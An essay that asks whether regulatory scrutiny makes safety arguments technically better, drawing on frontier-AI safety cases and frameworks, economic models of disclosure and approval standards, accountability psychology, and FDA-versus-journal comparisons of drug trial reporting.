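# Does regulatory scrutiny make developers' safety arguments technically better?

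## What is a safety argument, and what would make one technically better?

Companies that make drugs, medical devices, nuclear reactors and advanced AI models write documents to explain why their products are safe enough to use. Each document is built around a safety argument, a chain of claims, reasoning and evidence that aims to show that the product's risk is acceptable. In Britain, a government regulator examines the argument for a new reactor and can refuse permission to operate. The developer of an AI model usually decides for itself whether to release it, though some developers ask outsiders to comment. We might naturally expect tougher reviewers to get better arguments. To test that, we need to define "better" and find out whether the reviewers improved the arguments or only rejected the bad ones.

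### Claims, reasoning and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model gives hackers no dangerous help. One branch of the template claims that the model is poor at discovering software vulnerabilities, because it scores no higher on a suite of test tasks than the baseline for a cybersecurity apprentice. The argument assumes that a model which fails these tasks would also fail in real attacks, which holds only if the tasks and testing conditions represent such attacks. The template therefore states this condition as a separate claim, to be supported by experts or baseline experiments. It is a proof of concept and does not assess any actual model.

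A critic can challenge any step of such an argument. For example, a critic might object that the testers got less out of the model than a determined hacker would. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic prompting techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating capabilities was low. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater, meaning a reason why the evidence may not support the claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) gives incomplete evidence and gaps in reasoning as typical examples, and sorts the defeaters it collected into seven broad categories.

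A safety case is a structured document that sets out a safety argument for one system in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presumes that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Nuclear operators were the first in Britain to write safety cases, under an Act of 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees them today, uses the term broadly in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, to mean all the documents that justify safety at each stage from early design to decommissioning.

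*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI developers for mostly waiting until a model exists and then arguing that testers could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test, but they base their safety argument on design decisions made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is a small part of it.

AI developers have two further kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023 and to METR itself, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. A typical framework sets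 capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises further safeguards. It covers all of the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Keeping to a framework does not by itself amount to a safety argument, since the developer would still have to explain why models below the thresholds are safe enough, as Buhl and colleagues point out.

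In a risk report, an AI developer argues that the risk from particular models is at a stated level. Anthropic's first risk reports covered only sabotage by the model itself, and the company moved to general reports in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each should cover the threats the company considered, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk.

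### Who examines the argument

The three steps in using a safety case are writing it, reviewing it and deciding how to act on it. Scrutiny gets stronger as people outside the developer take over the reviewing and deciding.

When a developer does no more than publish its safety argument, any criticism comes from readers who have no authority to demand a reply.

Invited review is outside examination that the developer requests, scopes and can end, and that cannot block a release. Anthropic's policy sets out a fairly demanding version. The company selects reviewers who have no financial interest in it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, must approve the choice. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information. But the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily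 decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. A full outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers models past a high threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

A certifier whom the developer pays has more leverage, because the product cannot go on sale without the certificate. The standard example is conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Sometimes the manufacturer may do this alone. Otherwise, it pays a notified body, a private or public certifier designated by an EU state. The notified body can refuse to issue a certificate, but it may lose the customer if it does.

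In adversarial review, the reviewer looks for reasons to reject the argument and can withhold approval. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) surveyed six British industries and found that national regulators can typically withhold permission or withdraw it once given. A deficiency is such a reviewer's formal request that the applicant fix a gap or an error.

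This ranking describes formal powers, and a veto has little effect if the regulator never finds anything wrong. A lenient regulator accepts weak arguments, whatever the reason. It may do so because it is outmatched, meaning that it lacks the staff, expertise or access to find the flaws in an argument. It may also do so because it is captured, meaning that it systematically serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's, or because the law sets a low bar.

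Neither incapacity nor capture always leads a regulator to approve weak arguments. A regulator that cannot tell good arguments from bad may reject everything or ask the applicant endless trivial questions. A captured regulator may employ excellent engineers and may be harsh on newcomers who threaten established firms. One way to tell the two problems apart is to see how the regulator responds when an outside expert points out a broken inference in an argument it approved. If it acts on the criticism, the earlier approval was probably a failure of capacity. If it understands the criticism and keeps approving the same thing, more inspectors will not help. Sujan and colleagues worried mainly about capacity. They described authorities that were already stretched and understaffed, and cited Steinzor's argument that the American petrochemical industry should not adopt British-style safety cases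 because its regulator lacked the resources to review them.

### A working test of technical quality

Technical quality is how well the evidence and reasoning support the stated conclusion. A document about a dangerous product can have high technical quality if it concludes on good grounds that the danger is high.

The first test of a safety argument is its scope, since nobody can check a claim without limits. The AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch covers one year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, plus a set amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case.

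The evidence also has to bear on the claim. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three published safety cases for faulty reasoning. One concerned a European plan to fly aircraft with less vertical distance between them. It gave four premises for the claim that there was direct evidence that its flight-crew training design was valid. Three of the four were only that various parts of the training programme had a specification, which is no evidence that the training would work.

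Good evidence can still fail to support a conclusion, so the inference needs its own check. A preliminary safety case for the whole of European airspace included an argument that covered each region separately but didn't address what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Goemans and colleagues guard against the same mistake in AI by including in their template an explicit claim that risks which are acceptable individually remain acceptable together.

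Quantified uncertainty is harder to ask for. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, declined to set such a figure. They wrote that nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. This worry is fair. Greenwell and colleagues list "pseudo-precision" among their 33 fallacies, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. There is also no agreed level of confidence that counts as enough, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves practitioners to set the threshold case by case. A reasonable standard is for developers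 to give numbers with error ranges where the data can support them, and to say plainly where the data cannot.

A safety argument is also better when it deals openly with contrary evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming how engineers write these cases, treats confirmation bias as a natural hazard of the work, because the writers are arguing in the system's favour. It suggests searching systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and this can extend to writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. Developers may rebut an objection, change the system to meet it, or openly record it as a residual doubt. They should not silently drop it, and *Defeater Cards* asks for a written reason whenever they dismiss one. The most convincing case that Greenwell and colleagues read, for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, was weak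 on this point. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, and the case did not describe the ones they left out. ONR tells its inspectors to watch for a "good news culture", in which writers underplay difficulties or argue them away.

Finally, some possible observation should be able to prove the claim wrong. "The model did not beat the apprentice baseline on this suite" meets this standard, but "The model is safe" does not. A claim that testers found no danger is only as strong as their search, so the developer needs to show that the search would have caught the danger if it had been there.

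Scores on a test like this are rough. On nine pages of the vertical-separation case, one reviewer marked 15 faults and the other 18, but they agreed on only four. Part of the disagreement arose because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring error, and Greenwell and colleagues had not set out to measure agreement. Even so, one reader's count would be a weak basis for comparing two industries.

Length, compliance and a good safety record are easier to measure than the technical quality of an argument, but all three can mislead. Irrelevant material can distract a reader from a weakly supported claim, which is why "verbose argument" is also on the list of fallacies. Sujan and colleagues found petrochemical safety reports that often ran to several hundred pages, and some bulky automotive safety cases that did little more than comply with the letter of the standard. Feakins and colleagues call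 documents that merely rubber-stamp a product "paper safety". Compliance shows that a product is safe only if the rules are right for that product, which is often uncertain for a new technology.

A product's safety record depends on the product itself, its users and luck, as well as on the reasoning about its safety. Civil aircraft have extremely low accident rates, although their certification does not require a safety case. The record also provides almost no information about the risk of rare disasters. If a system runs for *n* years without an accident, and the risk is constant, a statistician can rule out only yearly accident rates above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Confirming a yearly rate below one in ten million would take about thirty million accident-free years.

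### Correction, anticipation and screening

If a fair test finds better arguments in documents that a regulator reviewed than in those that none did, the difference could have several causes. The regulator may have found deficiencies that the developers then fixed. The developers may have run missing experiments before submitting because they expected a hostile reader. The prospect of review may also have kept the makers of weak products from applying. Refusals and withdrawals likewise remove weak products from any sample that contains only approved ones.

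Average scores alone can't show whether developers wrote better documents or the weaker developers dropped out. Suppose that, of ten developers, five would write a document worth 4 out of 10 and five a document worth 8, for an average of 6. The average rises to 8 if a new regulator drives away the weaker five, even though no document has changed, and it also rises to 8 if those five raise their work to 8.

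More generally, let *q₀* be the quality that a document would have with no review in prospect, *q₁* its quality on submission and *q₂* its quality after review. The gap between the reviewed documents and what all developers would have written without review is then the sum of three terms:

- correction, the average of *q₂* − *q₁* among those who submit
- anticipation, the average of *q₁* − *q₀* among those who submit
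- screening, the average *q₀* among those who submit minus the average *q₀* among all developers

Outsiders usually see only *q₂*. Screening may well protect the public by keeping out products that nobody can defend, but that is no reason to think that facing a regulator would improve a particular developer's argument.

Correction is the easiest of these to measure. A researcher needs the first submission, the reviewer's letters, the final version, and graders who do not know which version they are reading. To measure anticipation, a researcher needs documents that a firm wrote when it expected no review, such as its files for a country that requires no approval, or its work from just before an unexpected change in the law. Evidence of screening comes from cancelled projects, withdrawn applications, and internal assessments of products that never reached the regulator.

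Sujan and colleagues note that safety cases are usually confidential. Greenwell and colleagues searched for public safety arguments across several industries and found only eight. Control groups are also scarce, because a new rule tends to bind a whole industry at once. Britain's railways came under safety case regulations in 1994, during privatisation, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate. This difficulty is one reason people still dispute whether safety cases work.

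AI developers publish more, but outsiders can check little of it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the new Risk Reports for their transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review also comes late. Under Anthropic's policy, the formal outside reviewers receive a report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have approved it. Any correction they prompt would tend to appear in the next report, by which time the models and the evidence will have changed.

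## Why should a sceptical reviewer improve an argument, and when does review backfire?

A developer knows more about its product than a reviewer does, and it decides what goes into its safety argument. Economists have shown that when evidence comes from someone who wants a particular answer, a reader who is suspicious enough will, under certain conditions, see all the evidence without having to demand any.

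### How a reader should interpret silence

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who decides how much to buy. The salesman may hide any of the data or describe it vaguely, but he cannot lie. Milgrom meant the model to also cover a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

Suppose a developer has run a safety test with a score from 1 (bad) to 4 (good). All four scores are equally likely, and the reviewer knows that the developer has the result. If the reviewer treated a missing score as average, or 2.5, developers with a 3 or a 4 would publish theirs. Only those with a 1 or a 2 would keep quiet, so a thoughtful reviewer would take silence to mean about 1.5. But then a developer with a 2 would do better to publish. Only developers with a 1 would still keep quiet, and they would gain nothing by it.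 Vague claims fail for the same reason. A developer with a 4 could truthfully write "at least 2", but it would do better to give the exact score, so the reviewer reads the phrase as 2.

In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always report exactly what he knows, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the exact report would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so no way of reporting can raise opinions on average. Since the buyer's opinion is never too low and is right on average, it must be right every time.

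Milgrom points out that the result requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the reported data. Suppose instead that half of all developers never ran the test, that their products are no better or worse than the rest, and that the reviewer cannot tell who they are. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass as untested. A perfectly rational reviewer would rate a silent developer at about 2.2, which is higher than a developer with a 1 would get by reporting its score. A developer that expects a bad score also has a reason not to run the test.

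A credulous reviewer who keeps assuming that undisclosed scores are average does even worse, because developers never disclose the low ones. Critics and rival firms may not solve this problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between information sources is not generally enough to protect a naive or ignorant decision maker, while a sophisticated and well-informed one may not need it. Competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

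Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported, and so is not fooled on average, but still learns less than a buyer who can take in more. An outmatched regulator with a thousand-page submission is in a similar position.

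Milgrom set aside another possible outcome as unreasonable. The buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither has a reason to change. A regulator that has already decided to approve seems more likely to behave like this than a buyer spending his own money.

Real evaluators seem to fall short of the ideal reader. In the experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, people playing researchers could use private information to choose a flattering sample before seeking an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved largely as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

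Disagreement between a developer and a reviewer has mixed effects even when both are rational. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals but starts from different beliefs. The further apart their beliefs are, the more reason the adviser has to gather evidence, partly to persuade the decision maker, but the less of that evidence she reveals. A developer facing a hostile reviewer might therefore run more tests but report a smaller share of them, unless the reviewer can find out which tests the developer ran.

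### How the approval standard selects the evidence

So far we have assumed that the developer already has its evidence. Usually it must first decide whether to pay for evidence, and that decision depends on what the reviewer will accept.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considered a firm that knows privately whether its product is any good and profits from approval either way. It must pay for a trial before it can apply. Let *C* be the cost of the trial, *B* the value of approval and *α* the chance that a useless product passes. The maker of a useless product expects to gain

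*αB* − *C*

from trying, so it stays away only if *α* is no greater than *C*/*B*. A regulator that commits to this ratio as its standard can keep out everyone whose product it would not want.

Suppose a trial costs 50 million dollars and approval is worth 1 billion. If 5 per cent of useless products pass, the maker of one breaks even on average. If 10 per cent pass, it expects to receive 100 million for its 50 million. It will lose the 50 million nine times out of ten, but a company that can afford that risk has a financial incentive to run the trial. To remove that incentive at a 10 per cent pass rate, the trial would have to cost at least 100 million or approval would have to be worth no more than 500 million.

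Tetenov put the ratio at around 15 per cent for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before a drug company seeks approval. On that figure, the conventional 5 per cent test is stricter than deterrence alone requires. But a uniform standard deters ineffective drugs least when approval would earn the most. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a 10-million-dollar trial for a drug that would earn 100 million. At a 5 per cent standard, the maker of a placebo expects to lose 5 million. If the drug would earn 1 billion instead, the maker expects to gain 40 million.

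One remedy is a contract that caps what a firm can earn according to how strong its statistical evidence is, which Bates and colleagues proposed in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). In the example above, the regulator could offer a licence worth up to 1 billion dollars for passing a test that 5 per cent of useless products pass, or one worth up to 500 million dollars for passing an easier test that 10 per cent of them pass. Neither offer would attract a firm that knew its product was useless. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to trials that change as results come in.

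These models describe who applies, so they mostly predict screening, as the previous section defined it. Some evidence suggests that firms do respond in this way. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) modelled how the regulator's threshold affects whether a firm takes part and what it reports, and found support for the model in public data on drug approvals. Screening can also remove good products. If a useful drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing a 50-million-dollar trial and approval would bring in only 60 million, a firm that ran the trial would lose money on average.

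When the question is safety, the approval standard may reward weak evidence. Suppose a product causes serious harm in one use out of a hundred, and the regulator approves any product that shows no harm in testing. A trial of 30 uses will miss the problem about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a trial of 300 uses, which costs more. A developer that only wants approval will choose the small trial. To get the large one, the regulator has to assume the product is dangerous and ask for evidence strong enough to overturn that assumption.

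Cheap tests also do little to deter developers whose products don't work. If a software evaluation costs 100,000 dollars and release is worth 1 billion, it is worth trying whenever the chance of a false pass exceeds one in ten thousand. A developer can also repeat the test. A useless product that passes 5 per cent of the time will more likely than not pass at least once in fourteen independent attempts, so a reviewer who sees only the success learns very little from it.

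### Why the reviewer needs to keep its word

Henry and Ottaviani (2019) studied a firm that gradually gathers evidence to persuade an evaluator in *Research and the Approval Process*. They compared arrangements that give the two sides different powers to commit in advance, and applied the comparison to drug approval.

An example shows why commitment matters. Approval is worth 200 million dollars, and a first trial costs 50 million and has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the regulator will decide on that trial alone, the firm expects to gain 30 million and goes ahead. Now suppose the regulator, which pays nothing for research, tends to respond to a successful trial by asking for another. The second trial would cost another 50 million and have a 60 per cent chance of success. After a first success the firm would agree, because it would then expect to gain 70 million by continuing. But before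 the first trial it has only a 40 per cent chance of reaching the second, so it expects to lose 22 million overall and never starts, which leaves the more demanding regulator with no evidence.

A regulator can have the opposite weakness. If it approves a product as soon as approval looks slightly better than refusal, the firm will stop testing at that point. A regulator that can commit to a higher standard can get more evidence, as long as the standard is not so high that firms give up. For some products, the research may cost more than it is worth to anyone. Henry and Ottaviani found that giving the firm authority is best for society when information is expensive enough to gather.

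### How people reason when they expect questions

The people who write safety arguments do not always calculate like the firms in these models. Psychologists have studied how expecting to justify an opinion changes the way people think about it.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards. Trained coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Thoughts scored 1 if the writer saw one side of the issue, 3 if the writer recognised several, and 5 if the writer also connected them.

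| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who did not know their audience's views and had not yet taken a position tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken a position looked for reasons why they were right, but only if they also expected to defend themselves. Those who knew their audience's views, and had time to think first, shifted their own views towards the audience's. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 for a liberal audience and 4.4 for a conservative one, compared with 4.8 for people with no audience.

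In their 1999 review of this kind of research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in the judgement itself. Holding people to account after they have committed themselves tends to make them defend what they did.

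Scepticism can make this defensiveness worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers had to answer for a failing policy. They were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and the board of directors was sceptical. A developer with a finished product, a launch date and a hostile reviewer is in much the same situation. Anthropic's late outside reviews have the same drawback.

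It is uncertain how far these findings apply to safety documents. A complex thought may still be wrong, and the highest average in the table is only half a point above the figure for people with no audience. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, 83 per cent of experiments on accountability took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used students. In that study, professional regulators assessed a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to explain their judgement took longer, remembered the facts better and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. This is encouraging, but it supports holding reviewers to account, and developers have more at stake in the outcome.

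The wider evidence on accountability is mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects. Yet Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only quite specialised ones make people more self-critical. Both claims could be true if experimenters have tended to study the forms that help. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what their key audiences would find acceptable over what was most accurate.

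### Checklists, vagueness and ritual

A developer given a detailed checklist knows what its audience wants. Tetlock's account implies that it will supply those items and think less about anything else. *Accountable for What?* tested a version of this idea by making people answer either for following specific rules or for meeting more general standards. It found tentative evidence that general standards led people to put more effort into their decisions. Specific rules did not make decisions more impartial, although impartiality is the usual argument for having them. The case against checklists is therefore plausible but not well established by experiment. Checklists also have an advantage in the disclosure model, because a reviewer with a list of required tests can notice that one is missing.

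Defensive vagueness arises when a reviewer challenges only what a document says and not what it omits. Suppose each precise claim has an independent 10 per cent chance of prompting a query that delays approval, and leaving a claim out has no penalty. A document with twenty such claims has an 88 per cent chance of at least one query, compared with 41 per cent for a document with five. A developer in a hurry will then write that testing "raised no significant concerns" and omit how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. Milgrom's buyer would assume the worst about such a sentence, but a reviewer who accepts it while questioning precise figures teaches developers to be vague.

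Even a reviewer's own research can discourage others from disclosing evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, a reader with better outside information can end up worse off, because others have less reason to disclose.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a more general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often find the work itself too hard to judge, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records that an auditor can check. In safety, an auditor might confirm that a company keeps a list of hazards, that a manager signed it and that a committee discussed it, without asking whether the engineers analysed the hazards correctly. Everyone can then take comfort from an inspection that revealed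 little about the danger. Power called such practices "rituals of verification". When an audit fails, people tend to blame the individual auditor and ask for more auditing.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss a similar risk among intelligence analysts. Holding analysts responsible for the quality of their reasoning can turn into "bureaucratic rituals" that they perform to deflect awkward questions. Holding people responsible for results can also distort their behaviour. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to keep earnings rising. Safety is even harder to judge by results because the worst disasters are so rare.

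Review can become a ritual even when everyone involved is honest. An official review of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed it was safe anyway. Money can also undermine review. Auditors in an Indian experiment reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

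### When theory predicts better arguments

Above all, the reviewer's decision has to matter to the developer and depend on the evidence. The reviewer does not need a legal veto, since the reader in Milgrom's model is only a customer. A large buyer or an insurer who assumed the worst about missing evidence could have the same effect. But customers have less reason to ask about harm to other people, so a regulator's power to refuse is harder to replace for those risks.

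The reviewer also has to know what evidence should exist. It can learn this by requiring developers to register tests before running them, as many drug companies must with clinical trials, and by looking at complete results instead of summaries. It should treat an unexplained gap in the evidence as a bad sign. It also needs a standard that a dangerous product is unlikely to pass, even if the developer runs the test many times and stands to make a lot of money.

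Developers should hear the reviewer's questions before they settle on an answer, ideally while they can still change the product. The economics and the psychology seem to conflict on how predictable the regulator should be. Firms invest in evidence when they can predict what the regulator will accept, but people think hardest when they cannot predict what their audience wants to hear. A regulator can partly meet both conditions by fixing in advance how strong the evidence must be and how long the review will take, while staying free to question any part of the argument.

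If review works this way, the developer will make most of the improvements before submitting anything. A sceptical reviewer may then find few deficiencies, just as a lenient one would. A researcher would have to read the first submissions to tell which kind of reviewer it was.

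## What changes when a drug or device maker must convince a regulator?

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and is acceptably safe. The company usually describes the same trials in medical journals, whose editors can reject an article but cannot block the drug's sale. The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, so researchers can compare those reports with the journal articles.

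### One set of trials, two accounts

The best-known comparison dates from 2008, when the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's files and looked for each one in the journals (reviewed in Ioannidis, 2008, *Effectiveness of antidepressants*). FDA reviewers had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main measure, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that made them look positive, and three appeared in a form that a reader could have recognised as failures. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful, although only about half of the 74 had succeeded.

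Companies had the same commercial reasons to impress the FDA as to impress doctors, but less opportunity to report their results selectively. The FDA receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, and a company must report the results of all its later-stage trials to win approval. The FDA is therefore like Milgrom's informed buyer, who knows what evidence exists and notices when some is missing. Journal readers at the time often could not know that a trial had taken place.

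That has partly changed. In 2005, medical journals began to require public registration of trials, and a 2007 US law required registration and reporting of results for many trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect sizes below are the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

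| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11 per cent comes from a slightly revised count of four accurate reports among 37 negative trials.)

Eight of the 15 negative trials of the newer drugs were still not published accurately. Five of these were trials of vilazodone, whose two positive trials were both published in journals. Two trials of desvenlafaxine appeared together in one article that reported a significant benefit. The article pooled the trials and used a different statistical method to account for dropouts than the main one in the FDA's files. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results that the FDA had reported, the benefit was no longer significant. The article disclosed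 that each trial had failed individually, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

Turner and colleagues think the registration rules played a major part in the improvement, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a company may find it harder to hide a trial with 440 patients than one with 150. Four drugs are too few to separate these causes. If registration did help, then journal readers, who can't block a drug's approval, may have received a fuller account simply because they could now find out which trials to ask about.

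Antidepressants could be an unusual case, since their trials often fail. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) looked at 164 trials from 33 applications for many kinds of new drug, all approved in 2001 and 2002. About five years later, journals had published 78 per cent of the trials. The FDA's reports contained 43 main results that did not favour the drug, and the articles left out 20 of them. Of the 99 overall conclusions that could be compared, nine had changed between the FDA's report and the article, all in the drug's favour. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all nine going the same way would be about 1 in 256.

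The pattern is not universal. In *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents* (2016), Amarilyo, Furst and colleagues examined eight drugs for rheumatoid arthritis and found that journals had published 33 of their 34 trials. The FDA reports and journal papers gave different figures for the drugs' benefit in 24 of 61 comparisons, but the FDA's figure was more favorable in 15 of these. Many of the differences came from rounding or from decisions about which patients to count, and none altered a trial's main conclusion.

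One likely reason for the contrast is that these arthritis drugs usually beat the placebo, so their makers had few failures to hide. The one unpublished trial found that low doses of the drug anakinra did not help. Turner and colleagues likewise expect the need for selective reporting to depend on how well a class of drugs works. If so, a regulator adds most to the record when the evidence is mixed.

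### How far this carries over to safety

These comparisons mostly concern whether drugs work. A trial of effectiveness usually has one main measure, which the company names beforehand, so an outsider with the plan can check whether the authors switched to another. Evidence of harm is much less orderly. Patients may suffer dozens of different problems, some of them unexpected, and the authors have to decide which to count and which to mention. Selective reporting of harms should be at least as easy, but we can't tell from the antidepressant figures how common it is.

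There is a little direct evidence. Turner's group found earlier that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely and inconsistently with the FDA's information. Amarilyo and colleagues compared how many arthritis patients left each trial because of adverse events. The figures in the FDA's report and the journal article differed in 28 of 55 comparisons. The drug looked safer in the FDA's report in 17 of these and safer in the journal in 11. The researchers could not explain the difference in 20 of the 28.

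One of these cases shows how hard such discrepancies are to interpret. In a trial of anakinra, the FDA counted 24 withdrawals in the placebo group and between 18 and 20 in each group on the drug. The published article gave 6 for the placebo and 6, 8 and 13 for the three doses. The article's lower counts make the trial as a whole look easier for patients to tolerate, but they also make the drug look worse than the placebo, whereas the FDA's counts make it look slightly better. The discrepancy therefore probably wasn't an attempt to make anakinra look good.

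The FDA's own reviewers write its reports and reanalyse the data, so the reports are not examples of how a company argues when it faces a regulator. The comparisons show that the regulator had more complete evidence than the public did, but not that the companies reasoned better in their applications.

Even a complete file of trials can leave important questions unanswered if the regulator didn't ask for the right trials. Ioannidis notes that antidepressant trials typically lasted six weeks, although many patients take the drugs for much longer, and that they tended to exclude people with other illnesses. The average effect size in the FDA's files was well below 0.50, which a British advisory body had proposed as the smallest clinically important effect, though Ioannidis grants that any such cut-off is arbitrary. The companies had given the FDA the trials it asked for, but short trials against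 a placebo may reveal little about long-term harm.

A regulator's filter can even distort evidence that nobody has tampered with. Ioannidis simulated a drug with a true effect of 0.20, tested in 40 countries with five small trials in each. A country approves the drug only if its own five trials average at least 0.20, which happens about half the time. If the results of single trials have a standard deviation of 0.40, then averages of five have a standard deviation of 0.40/√5, or about 0.18. The upper half of a bell curve has its mean 0.80 standard deviations above the centre, so the average result in the countries that approve is

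0.20 + 0.80 × 0.18 ≈ 0.34

The approved files overstate the effect by about 70 per cent, even though every trial was run honestly. Studies of only approved products have the same bias.

### What companies say when the FDA refuses

When the FDA declines to approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. For many years the FDA kept these letters confidential while an application was pending, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

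FDA researchers checked those announcements against 61 letters from 2008 to 2013. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015), they split the letters into 687 statements and found matching statements in press releases for only 93 of them, or 14 per cent. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter.

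Companies' press releases disclosed as little about safety as about minor paperwork, which they might reasonably leave out. The releases matched 22 of the 150 safety statements in the regulator's letters. Thirty-two letters called for a new clinical trial, and 19 of the corresponding press releases mentioned it. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who received the treatment, which only one press release mentioned.

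Peter Lurie, who led the study, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the statements companies did make were typically accurate. The companies behaved much like Milgrom's salesman, who cannot lie but can withhold information. A press release is a short notice written largely for investors, so it shouldn't be treated as the company's best attempt at a safety argument, but it does show how much a company will leave out when readers cannot see the letter.

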